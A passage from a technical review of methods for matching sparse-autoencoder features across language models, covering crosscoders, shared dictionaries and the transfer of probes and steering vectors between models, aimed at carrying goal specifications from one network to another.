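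Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 24,576 features on each of Pythia's 12 layers and Mamba's 24. They ran both models on one million tokens of web text, and for each Pythia feature they took the highest correlation with any Mamba feature. These correlations averaged 0.74, and more than 30% of Pythia's features had one above 0.95. Individual neurons, compared the same way, showed almost no similarity. Matching features also tended to be at the same relative depth, so a feature in Pythia's layer 5 most often matched one near Mamba's layer 10.

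For comparison, Wang and colleagues matched Pythia with a copy trained from another seed and got an average of 0.76. They also matched Pythia with itself, using a second set of SAEs trained from a different seed, and got 0.81. The average of 0.74 across architectures was therefore only 0.02 lower than the average across model seeds. Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect score was present even when only the SAEs changed.

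Features with a correlation near 1 were mostly very simple, typically firing on a single token such as a suffix, a digit or a punctuation mark. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences in activation strength, since two features can share a theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Most features with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear meaning. GPT-4o's ratings of complexity showed the same pattern, though it was weaker when only the SAE's seed changed. The weaker matches between complex features are a problem for carrying a specification from one network to another, because a goal is more likely to concern a theme than a single token.

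### The geometry of matched features

*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) examines whether matched features also have similar positions relative to each other. It pairs features by correlation, then compares their directions in the two dictionaries.

The comparison used two scores, one from singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) and one from representational similarity analysis (RSA). SVCCA keeps the main directions of variation in each set of features, finds the linear combinations of them that correlate best across the pairs, and averages these correlations. RSA lists the distances between features in each dictionary and calculates the rank correlation between the two lists. The SVCCA score can be high even if one space is a stretched version of the other, but stretching lowers the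 RSA score.

Lan and colleagues filtered the feature pairs before comparing them, typically keeping about 20%. They removed pairs in which a feature responded strongly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs whose features shared no word among the five tokens that activated each most, and cases where several features had the same partner.

The remaining pairs between a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 when Lan and colleagues paired the features at random. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairs. A linear map would therefore fit the main directions fairly well, but the distances between features agree only weakly. RSA may understate the similarity here, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the distances are nearly equal and small errors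 can change their order.

The filters have a large effect on the scores. For one pair of layers in two Pythia models, removing features that shared a partner raised SVCCA from 0.03 to 0.35. For two dictionaries trained on a tiny one-layer model, removing features that responded to full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94. The filtered scores therefore describe the features that match well, and the feature in a specification might not be among them. Lan and colleagues claim only that parts of the feature spaces are similar.

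The samples were also small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models. A feature active on one token in 10,000 would fire about twice in such a sample, and with 16,384 candidates, an unrelated feature could match it by chance.

The similarity doesn't come from the text alone. When Lan and colleagues compared SAEs trained on Pythia-70m with SAEs trained on the same model with random weights, only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filters, and the scores were very low.

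Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that respond to related words. Between layers of Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, 24 features for emotion words had an SVCCA score of 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled, and 32 features for countries scored 0.72, against 0.14. Between two generations of Gemma, the emotion words scored 0.60, but the countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly above the shuffled score of 0.17. The groups come from lists of keywords, so they represent concepts only loosely. For example, one of the most common words in the Pythia models' emotion group was "free".

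### Two dictionaries for the same network

Paulo and Belrose tested how much a dictionary depends on its random seed. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations of the same model, in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Because both dictionaries use the same coordinates, the researchers could compare their weights directly. They ran the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

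Paulo and Belrose found that 42% of features were shared for a dictionary of 32,768 features on Pythia-160M, but only 30% for a dictionary of 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B. Even shared features can point in noticeably different directions, because the cosine threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

Overlap between dictionaries fell with dictionary size and rose with longer training. With nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight, and this share was falling slowly as the number of dictionaries grew.

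Many of the features without a match still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but its assigned partner in the other dictionary responded to short fragments inside longer, often non-English words. If the first dictionary belonged to A and the second to B, a detector for these citations would fire on the fragments instead.

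An earlier study, *Mechanistic Permutability* (Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov, 2024), matched SAE features between layers of Gemma 2 by their weights. The method first multiplies each feature's direction by its JumpReLU threshold, to account for the feature's usual strength as well. The study found many pairs with the same meaning after about the tenth layer. However, Paulo and Belrose learned from the researchers who made the SAEs that all the SAEs had started from the same seed. This may have made the features easier to match, an advantage that separately trained networks don't have.

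Two differences between the studies may help reconcile the 30% figure with the average correlation of 0.81 that Wang and colleagues found between SAE seeds. First, the studies measured different things, and features can fire on mostly the same tokens while their directions differ. Second, Wang and colleagues used ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, while Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK and found that ReLU dictionaries overlapped more.

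### What the unstable features do

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. They then checked whether each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the others, counting a match when the decoder cosine similarity was at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

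About 52% of the features were stable and 10% unstable. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the dictionaries. These results are more optimistic than the result for Llama 3, but the model was smaller and the matching rule didn't require the encoder weights to match.

The type of SAE made a large difference. The table compares three types with similar numbers of active features.

| SAE type | Active features | Variance explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
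|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

ReLU features were the most reproducible but gave the least accurate reconstruction.

Unstable features contributed little to the SAE's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less often. Removing the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-word predictions much less than removing the stable ones. Seed dependence is therefore less of a problem for describing a model as a whole, but it could still matter for a specification, which may depend on a feature with little variance.

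The descriptions of the two groups also differed. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while the word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group's descriptions and 32% of the stable group's. GPT-5 could tell the groups apart with 88% accuracy from the descriptions alone. A feature described as "the substring 'wr' at the start of words" would therefore be a riskier choice than one for phrases that express purpose.

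This may be compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that simple features match best, because they compared activations between different models. Complexity mattered less when only the SAE's seed changed. Features for broader themes may therefore reappear reliably in new dictionaries for the same model but match less closely in another model.

A feature can have a clear description without being reproducible. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Its features could still score highly for interpretability, but few were stable.

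### Reproducible subspaces

Unstable features rarely reappear individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they occupy much the same part of the activation space in every dictionary. The main directions of the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in the others.

This could happen when many features lie in a single plane. An SAE can represent points in the plane with several different sets of directions, and if these work about equally well, the seed determines which set it learns. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this with artificial data that had 80 features spread over a 32-dimensional space and another 20 confined to a plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. They acknowledge that this shows one way instability can arise but doesn't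 prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises that way.

The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also very large. Measured by effective rank, the unstable features occupied 59–65% of the available dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable ones. Agreement between subspaces this large is a much weaker result than agreement on a plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues also used the repeated runs to build a more stable dictionary. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the features that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE and had fewer unstable features. It would be a sensible dictionary to use for writing a specification for A, but building it requires training several SAEs.

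### More training data

Training on more data makes features more reproducible. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%. The share of stable features kept rising, but increasingly slowly.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied much smaller amounts of data, comparing SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's rule for shared features. The diminishing returns were mainly in measures such as reconstruction, which was often close to its final value by 25 million tokens. Reproducibility took much longer to improve. The table shows the share of features in Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that matched the 500-million-token reference.

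| SAE type | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

BatchTopK applies the TopK rule to a whole batch of inputs at once. In both rows, each additional million tokens helped less after 25 million than before.

These figures may overstate how well independently trained dictionaries would agree. Ghosh and colleagues list three matched pairs as examples, and in two of them the feature has the same number in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely among at least 16,384 features if the starting weights were unrelated, so the runs probably shared a seed.

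The examples also show that weakly matched features can have little in common. In a pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, one feature responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. The only pair whose features had essentially the same meaning was the one with a similarity above 0.8, where both responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

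Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data eventually learn the same features if training finds the best solution and all best solutions contain the same features. The second condition, a form of identifiability, fails when several sets of directions work equally well, as may happen for features in a plane. No amount of data then determines which set an SAE will learn.

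### Naming one feature or naming a subspace

A specification defined on network A stays unambiguous despite seed dependence, because its author can keep using the dictionary in which they found the feature. The difficulty is that network B's dictionary may divide that part of the space differently, so that no single feature corresponds to A's even if B represents the property well. Failing to find a match is therefore only weak evidence that B lacks the property.

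Training more dictionaries on B would help, but probably only slowly, as in the test with nine dictionaries for Pythia-160M.

A partner can also be useful even if its direction is wrong, since a detector only needs to fire on the right inputs. Ghosh and colleagues tested how well the best single feature in a dictionary could recognize a labelled concept. For ReLU dictionaries with 16,384 features, accuracy was about 76% after 5 million tokens and 81% after 500 million, a small difference given how few features matched. Each dictionary seems to contain some feature that detects the concept fairly well, so the low percentages of shared features probably make detection look less reliable than it is.

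It would be sensible to examine the tokens on which only one of the two features fires. In the example with a correlation of 0.70, a few dozen such tokens would immediately show that the partner feature also responds to something else.

A specification can instead refer to the subspace that a group of features spans. Suppose part of an activation vector lies in a plane, with coordinates (3, 4). A dictionary whose directions lie along the axes gives readings of 3 and 4, while one whose directions are rotated by 45 degrees gives about 4.9 and 0.7. A detector that fires when the second reading exceeds 3.5 would fire with the first dictionary but not with the rotated one. The vector's length in the plane is 5 in both cases, so a specification that uses the length would not depend on which directions the SAE learned.

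Using the length loses precision, because it shows that something in the subspace is active but not what it is. For example, the length in a subspace for dates might show that a text mentions a date, but not that the date is in March. That would be enough for some goals. Lan and colleagues' scores for groups of related words suggest that subspaces like these often correspond between models, but the result for countries in the Gemma models shows that one can't assume they do.

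Distinguishing directions within the subspace requires a map between A's version of it and B's. It may then be simpler to map the original direction with an affine T, which doesn't require a dictionary for B. Researchers have transferred whole SAEs between language models this way. Another option is to train one dictionary on both networks together, so that they share a list of features.

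## Dictionaries and interfaces trained on several models at once

Matching two separately trained dictionaries often fails because each may divide the same properties into features differently. The alternative is to train one set of features on several models together, so that each feature has the same index in all of them. A specification that names a feature then needs no translation between models. The main worry is that joint training might produce this agreement by dropping whatever only one of the models represents.

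### Crosscoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder at the AI company Anthropic, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). It is a sparse autoencoder that reads several models at once. For networks A and B, it computes a single list of feature activations,

f(x) = ReLU(W_A φ_A(x) + W_B φ_B(x) + b),

and rebuilds each network's vector from that list with a separate decoder. Let d_i^A and d_i^B be the directions of feature i in the two decoders. Training minimises the average of

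‖φ_A − φ̂_A‖² + ‖φ_B − φ̂_B‖² + λ Σ f_i (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖),

where φ̂_A and φ̂_B are the rebuilt vectors. If only A represents a property, feature i doesn't help to rebuild B's vector, and the penalty shrinks d_i^B to zero. The relative norm

r_i = ‖d_i^B‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

is therefore near 0.5 for a shared feature, near 0 for one exclusive to A, and near 1 for one exclusive to B. Researchers mainly use it for model diffing, which compares a model with a further-trained version of itself to find out what the extra training changed.

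The relative norm could also indicate that B lacks a feature before anyone relies on a detector transferred from A. But f_i depends on both networks, so using it as a detector for B requires running A as well, and it may fire because of A alone.

### Shared features that look exclusive

A decoder norm of zero doesn't prove that a network lacks a feature. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025), Minder, Dumas and colleagues describe two ways the sparsity penalty can make a feature look exclusive to one network when it isn't.

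The first affects features that are weak in one network. Suppose a feature is on with activation 1, and contributes a vector of length α to A and one of length β to B. If the decoder directions are right and have lengths a and b, the loss is

(α − a)² + (β − b)² + λ(a + b).

The best lengths are a = α − λ/2 and b = β − λ/2, with negative values replaced by zero. With α = 1, β = 0.2 and λ = 0.5, a is 0.75 and b is 0. The feature then looks exclusive to A, although B has it at a fifth of the strength.

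The second problem is that the penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two exclusive ones. A shared feature adds λf(‖d^A‖ + ‖d^B‖) to the penalty, and two exclusive features that fire on the same inputs add λf‖d^A‖ + λf‖d^B‖. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared version, and B's copy of a property can end up in other features.

Minder and colleagues propose a check called latent scaling, which estimates how strongly a feature that appears exclusive to one model is present in each model's activations. They also replace the sparsity penalty with the BatchTopK rule, which limits how many features are active instead of how large they are. One shared feature uses less of that limit than two exclusive copies, so training favours the shared one. In their comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version, BatchTopK greatly reduced the number of features wrongly identified as exclusive.

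### Crosscoders for different architectures

A model and its chat version have the same tokenizer, so their activations are easy to pair. Models from different families may split text differently. For example, one model may treat "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, walk through both token sequences together. Where the tokens differ, they extend whichever piece of text is shorter until the two pieces match, then pair the activations at the last token of each piece.

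They also reserve part of the dictionary for each model's exclusive features, which can't be used to reconstruct the other model's activations. The exclusive features they found include one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in a Qwen model and one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model. A specification could easily concern features like these, so dropping exclusive features would be a serious loss.

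### One adapter pair per model

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, train a shared space of ordinary vectors before building any tools on it. Each model m has an encoder E_m into the space and a decoder D_m out of it. Both consist of a fixed rescaling, a linear adapter specific to the model, and a small nonlinear network that all the models share. The map from B to A is

T(h) = D_A(E_B(h)),

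as in vec2vec, but here the training uses paired inputs. Ten models would need 90 separate maps to connect every pair in both directions, but only ten pairs of adapters.

The source models were versions of Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3 with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues ran them on the same texts and took the activations halfway through each model. They trained the encoders and decoders to reconstruct each model's own vector and every other model's vector, and to place the same text at nearby points in the shared space.

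Adding a model means training only its adapters, on unlabelled text, while everything else stays frozen. The new adapters must rebuild the model's own vectors and place each text close to the average of where the source models place it. OLMo-2-7B was added this way. In a test with 10,000 text positions, its shared vector was closest to another model's vector for the same text 99.6% of the time.

They then trained one SAE on the shared vectors of the four source models and compared the 32 most active features for each pair of models on the same text. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.591 to 0.614. An overlap of 0.6 means that the two models share about 24 of the 32 features, while unrelated sets would have an overlap of about 0.001. The pairs that included OLMo were in the same range, although the SAE had never trained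 on OLMo's vectors.

The shared SAE loses more information than separate ones. Replacing a model's activations with the shared SAE's reconstructions raised the next-token loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for an SAE trained on that model alone. Kim and colleagues say the shared SAE retains 94% to 99% of the separate SAEs' usefulness, but zero on their scale means erasing the activations entirely, which makes almost any reconstruction look good.

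Simple probes for nine properties, such as toxicity and sentiment, carried over well to OLMo. Trained on the source models' shared vectors, they had an average AUROC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on OLMo. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.) The bias probe carried over less well, with an AUROC of at least 0.956 on the source models but 0.853 on OLMo.

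Kim and colleagues also tested a more complex tool, an existing system that describes Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words. They mapped activations into Qwen2.5-7B and trained a classifier to recognize the nine properties from the system's descriptions. With OLMo's activations, the classifier recognized 86% to 100% of the examples for eight properties but only 6% for sentiment. The shared-space probe for sentiment worked on OLMo, so the information was probably lost between the shared space and the description.

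These results also come from models selected for compatibility. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map between each of nine candidates and Llama. They rejected five, including Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-4B, because their maps identified the right text less than 5% of the time. The rejected models may still be compatible, since another project has included a smaller Gemma 3 model in a shared dictionary.

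### SharedSAE

In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four models from different families, each with one to two billion parameters, using four million matched text positions. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, and 128 features are active at a time.

If a_m is the list of activations from model m's encoder, the active features are usually the 128 largest entries of

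Σ a_m / ‖a_m‖,

where the sum runs over the models. Dividing by the length matters because typical activation sizes differ by a factor of about a thousand across these models, and Gemma would otherwise decide almost every choice. In half of the training steps, one randomly chosen model selects the features alone, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model. The loss rewards each model's decoder for rebuilding its own vector from its own activations, and also from every other model's.

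The table compares it with earlier designs, with results averaged over the four models. USAE encodes each batch with one model's encoder and decodes it with every model's decoder. SPARC selects features by adding the models' activations without balancing them. "Loss recovered" is 1 if next-token predictions are as good with the reconstruction as with the original activations, and 0 if they are no better than with the average vector.

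| Method | Variance explained | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE, one model selecting | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| SPARC, one model selecting | 0.613 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

Much of the crosscoder's deficit comes from Gemma, where it explained only 23% of the variance. It explained 68% to 69% for the other three models, still well below SharedSAE's 79% to 80%.

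SharedSAE also translates between models better than a linear map. In an earlier, shorter training run, vectors rebuilt from another model's features explained 73% of the variance on average, compared with 61% for the best ridge regression between the raw activations.

Researchers can add a new model by training an encoder and decoder for it while keeping the dictionary frozen. When Ognev and colleagues left out each of the four models in turn and added it afterwards, the dictionary explained on average 98% as much variance as the model's own SAE did. Qwen3.5, which has a different kind of architecture, reached 97% when features were selected using that model alone during part of its training, but only 43% without this step.

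### Does joint training force models to look alike?

Requiring all the models to use the same 128 features guarantees some agreement, so Ognev and colleagues let each model select its features independently. The four models still had an average of 59 of their 128 features in common. A feature's activations in two models had a median correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.43 for separate SAEs matched afterwards and 0.77 for two SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds. Random shuffles that preserved how often each model used each feature gave a correlation of about 0 and about three features in common.

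Another of their measures, the effective number of models that use each feature, is much less informative. It equals 4 when all four models use the feature equally often. The observed value was 3.88, but the shuffled data gave 3.65, so the measure mainly shows that each model uses most of the dictionary.

Letting each model select alone removes the agreement that the selection rule imposes, but the encoders were still trained to agree. To measure the effect of this training, Ognev and colleagues removed the part of the loss that rewards reconstructing one model from another. In this earlier setup, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the number of top activating positions shared by all four models fell from 20 to 10 out of 50. Training for agreement therefore produces some of the agreement, but much of it remains without that training. Each model's own reconstruction was almost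 equally good either way, so training for agreement reduced the explained variance very little. Even a small reduction could matter for a specification that depends on a feature with little variance.

They also searched the dictionary for features exclusive to one model. When features were selected for each model separately, 1,144 were regularly active in only one model, but most of these correlated well with the other models' activations. They checked the 66 that didn't using the encoders' raw responses, without any selection, and found that 24 responded in only one model. These 24 make up 0.07% of the dictionary, and 21 of them belonged to Gemma.

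The models may have more exclusive features than this search found, because SharedSAE's design works against such features in two ways. The joint selection adds up a feature's strength across all four models, so an exclusive feature must be four times as strong in its one model as a shared feature is in each to rank equally. SharedSAE also fixes the length of every decoder direction at 1, so an exclusive feature adds error whenever another model's decoder uses it. A crosscoder can avoid this error by shrinking the feature's direction to zero in the other decoders. Exclusive features are therefore the ones SharedSAE is most likely to miss, and they may account for part of the 2.8 points of variance that separate SAEs explain and SharedSAE doesn't.

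Ognev and colleagues generated three artificial models from 512 known concepts, and the shared dictionary recovered as many of the concepts as separate SAEs did. This is good evidence that sharing a dictionary doesn't hinder the recovery of concepts that all the models have, but it doesn't settle whether sharing loses concepts that only some models have. A more relevant test would give each model some concepts that the others lack and count how many of those the shared dictionary recovers.

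The shared space that Kim and colleagues built is also limited by its width. It has 3,072 dimensions, while OLMo's activations have 4,096. The initial rescaling gives most directions about the same variance, so the shared space should keep about 3,072/4,096, or 75%, of OLMo's variance, and the measured share was 73%. Training also rewards OLMo's encoder for matching the other models, so the missing quarter probably contains a lot of what only OLMo represents. The loss did not show up in retrieval, which stayed above 99.5%.

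### Compatibility specified before training

A group that trains its own models could agree on a common format first. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes publishing a contract that different developers can follow without seeing each other's models. It states at what point in the calculation a network hands over a vector, what the vector must mean, and what the receiving network must be able to do with it. In the main version, training minimises

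L_task + λ L_anchor,

where L_anchor penalizes the network if a fixed public decoder can't read the agreed meaning from the vector. The rest of the network can develop freely.

The first test used eight tiny networks that all answered a lookup task perfectly. When one network received another's four-number vector in place of its own, accuracy was 100% for networks trained with the public meaning and 36% for those trained only on the task. No mapping was fitted between any two networks. In a similar experiment, removing L_anchor while keeping the four-number format eliminated the benefit of transfer, so a narrow common format was not enough.

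Another test checked that the receiver does part of the computation itself. The sender computed (s + r₁) mod 4, and the receiver had to add a number r₂ that the sender never saw, so the sender's information alone allows only 25% accuracy. On a scale where 0 is the receiver's performance on corrupted input and 1 is its normal performance, transferred vectors scored 0.84, compared with 0.05 for vectors from corrupted inputs.

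Bagheri also tested whether models trained later could join. Bagheri transferred vectors between ten image classifiers of one design and ten of another design trained afterwards, and the transfers met a target fixed in advance in both directions. The target compared the transferred vectors with an idealized vector instead of the receiver's own. In a separate experiment that used the receiver's own vectors as the baseline, the recovery score fell from 0.48 to 0.36 in one direction and rose from 0.39 to 0.47 in the other. Meeting the target therefore doesn't guarantee that one network's vectors can replace another's without loss.

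Agreement under the public decoder doesn't guarantee that the receiver will perform equally well, either. When Bagheri altered vectors in a memory task along directions that this decoder discards, the decoded meaning hardly changed, but the receiver's average squared error rose from 0.0085 to as much as 0.0266. Swapping naturally occurring differences in those directions did no harm, so the problem may be limited to unusual vectors.

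These experiments used small networks and mostly artificial tasks with meanings that are easy to label. The method can't help with existing language models. For the small networks, a shared format fitted after training worked almost as well, but it required access to the trained models' internal states.

### Goals that depend on something outside the shared set

Bagheri provides the most direct evidence about such goals, using an incomplete contract. Bagheri trained networks to remember four independent properties, each with four possible values, but the contract specified a meaning for only three of them. Those three transferred between networks with 95% accuracy, while the fourth transferred with 26%, about the same as guessing. A probe could read the fourth property almost perfectly within each network, so the networks had all learned it but encoded it differently.

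A detector for the fourth property would therefore work on A but fail on B, even though B has the necessary information. Fitting a map from B to A for that property would fix this, as would adding the property to the contract and retraining. If B lacks the property, the detector carried over from A can respond only to things that happen to correlate with it. If the shared dictionary has dropped the property, whoever writes the goal can't express it in shared features and may settle for a similar feature without noticing the difference.

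Before carrying a goal specification from model A to model B, it would be sensible to check whether the shared features preserve it. One can compute the specification on A alone, first from the original activations and then from the activations rebuilt through the shared features. If the two results disagree on the distinctions that matter, the shared features have lost part of the goal, regardless of what B represents. If they agree, one can then check whether the relevant features respond to the same inputs when B's encoder runs alone. Crosscoders with features reserved for each model can help explain a failure, because they look for features exclusive to one model instead of discouraging them.

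## Transferring probes and steering vectors between language models

A linear probe consists of a direction and a threshold, which makes it the simplest specification to transfer from one language model to another. Researchers have transferred probes for truthfulness, sentiment, deception and harmful requests, and usually compared them with probes trained directly on the receiving model. Transferred probes tend to keep most of their accuracy if the map between the models was fitted on text similar to the text the probes are applied to. It is less clear whether they always detect the property they are named after.

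### The probe rule and the steering rule

Researchers usually fit the affine map between two models by regression on their activations for the same ordinary text. If the map from B to A is h_A ≈ M h_B + b, a probe on A with direction w becomes a probe on B with direction Mᵀw.

A steering vector changes the activations instead of reading them, so it needs a map in the other direction, from A to B: h_B ≈ N h_A + c. If steering moves A's activation from h_A to h_A + v, the corresponding activation in B moves from N h_A + c to N(h_A + v) + c. The constant c cancels in the difference, so the steering vector in B is Nv.

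Suppose that each model has two features and that h_A = diag(2, 0.5) h_B, so A's first number is twice B's and its second is half of B's. The probe (1, 1) adds A's two numbers together. To get the same score from B, one doubles the first number and halves the second, so the probe becomes (2, 0.5). The steering vector (1, 1) raises each of A's numbers by 1. The matching change in B is 0.5 in the first number and 2 in the second, so the steering vector becomes (0.5, 2). The cosine between the two results is

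(2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2) / (2² + 0.5²) = 2 / 4.25 ≈ 0.47,

which is an angle of about 62 degrees, although both started as the same direction in A. With exact maps, the two rules also preserve the effect of steering on the probe's score. Adding (1, 1) in A raises the score by 2, and so does adding (0.5, 2) in B.

Using the wrong rule can greatly change the effect of steering. Steering B with (2, 0.5) would be like steering A with (4, 0.25), which pushes hard along the first feature and barely along the second. The rules agree only when the map is a rotation, and Murphy and Brostow found that it roughly is for word directions.

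In practice, the learned maps between two models are never exact inverses of each other, because the models often have different numbers of dimensions and each regression shrinks whatever it can't predict well.

### Smaller and larger models of one family

Chen and colleagues learned maps between a smaller and a larger model in each of three families (Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2), using direct matching on web text. They tested the maps by stitching the models together and measuring how well the result predicted the next token. Feeding the 9-billion-parameter Gemma's activations into the 2-billion-parameter one raised the smaller model's loss by 8%, while the opposite stitch raised the larger model's loss by 39%. Stitching into the smaller model also raised loss proportionally less in the other two families. This favours transferring probes from a small model to a large one, because that transfer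 uses the map into the smaller model. Transferring a steering vector in the same direction uses the map into the larger model, which performed worse.

A sparse autoencoder needs the probe rule for its encoder and the steering rule for its decoder. If A's encoder is W_enc h + b_enc and its decoder is W_dec z + b_dec, the carried versions are

encoder: (W_enc M) h + (W_enc b + b_enc),
decoder: (N W_dec) z + (N b_dec + c).

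The transferred autoencoders were much less accurate than the originals. One trained on the smaller Gemma model left 21% of the variance unexplained in that model and 42% in the larger one, partly because its directions can span only as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Transferred autoencoders were still a good starting point for further training. On the larger Pythia model, one needed 30% to 50% less computation than an autoencoder trained from scratch to explain about 90% of the variance.

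Chen and colleagues also transferred probes that read only a few sparse features. These worked fairly well on most of eight datasets, but poorly on those about programming code and identifying a text's language. When they retrained the probes on the larger model using the same transferred features, accuracy was close to that of probes built on the larger model's own features. The transferred features therefore still contained the information, but the original probes' weights no longer suited them.

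The steering test used vectors that make Gemma answer in another language. For six of the 20 languages, the table gives the percentage of 163 responses that were in the intended language.

| Language | Small model, own vector | Small model, carried vector | Large model, own vector | Large model, carried vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
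| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Transferred vectors worked best for languages that are common in web text. For Hungarian and Latvian, the smaller model's own vector steered it well, but the larger model's vector had almost no effect on it. Oddly, for French, the vector transferred to the larger model worked far better than that model's own, so a model's own vector can be a poor baseline for judging a transferred one.

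To find out which features transfer badly, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping their structure but changing their meaning. They called a feature structural if it was active in every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. Structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Semantic features mostly transferred either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use their extra dimensions for increasingly specific meanings. The poor transfer of some semantic features is worrying because a goal is more likely to depend on meaning than on sentence structure.

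Steering vectors for format instructions transferred less well than those for language. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they computed the vectors on chat prompts, which contain special markers that never occur in the web text used to fit the map.

### Probes and steering vectors between families

Transfer between models from different families is a harder test. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They fitted a separate ridge regression for each of the six ordered pairs of models, using 12,800 Wikipedia passages. They then transferred tools for truthfulness and for positive sentiment across every pair, for twelve tests in total.

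Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the receiving model's own probes. This measure somewhat understates the loss when performance is near the maximum. For example, if the receiving model's own probe ranks 97% of pairs correctly and the transferred probe keeps 85% of the part above 50%, the transferred probe ranks about 90% correctly and makes more than three times as many errors. Sadeghi and Becker also measured the distance between the two classes' scores relative to their spread, and transferred probes kept 65% to 79% of that separation.

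For steering, Sadeghi and Becker used the mean difference, the vector from the average activations of one class to those of the other. They compared all vectors at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally. The transferred vectors had 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors. This was below the share of performance that the transferred probe kept in 11 of the 12 tests, or 9 of 12 on the stricter scale. By their preset criteria, nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive, and all the tests used the same three models. The results therefore show only a tendency for probes to transfer better than steering vectors.

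The tests of the wrong rule gave a clearer result:

- Probes carried into Gemma kept 86% to 91% of the performance above chance with the probe rule, and between −10% and 17% with the steering rule.
- Steering vectors carried out of Gemma kept 62% to 81% of the effect with the steering rule, and between −13% and 7% with the probe rule.

Between Llama and Qwen the wrong rule did less harm, so a researcher who tested only those two might not notice the mistake.

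The best probe and the best steering vector can differ even within one model. A good probe gives little weight to directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot. The standard formula for such a probe is Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class means and Σ is the covariance within each class. If Δ = (1, 1) and the variances are 1 and 9, the probe is proportional to (9, 1), while the steering vector Δ is (1, 1). Under an exact affine map between models, Δ transfers by the steering rule and Σ⁻¹Δ by the probe rule, so the angle between them can change.

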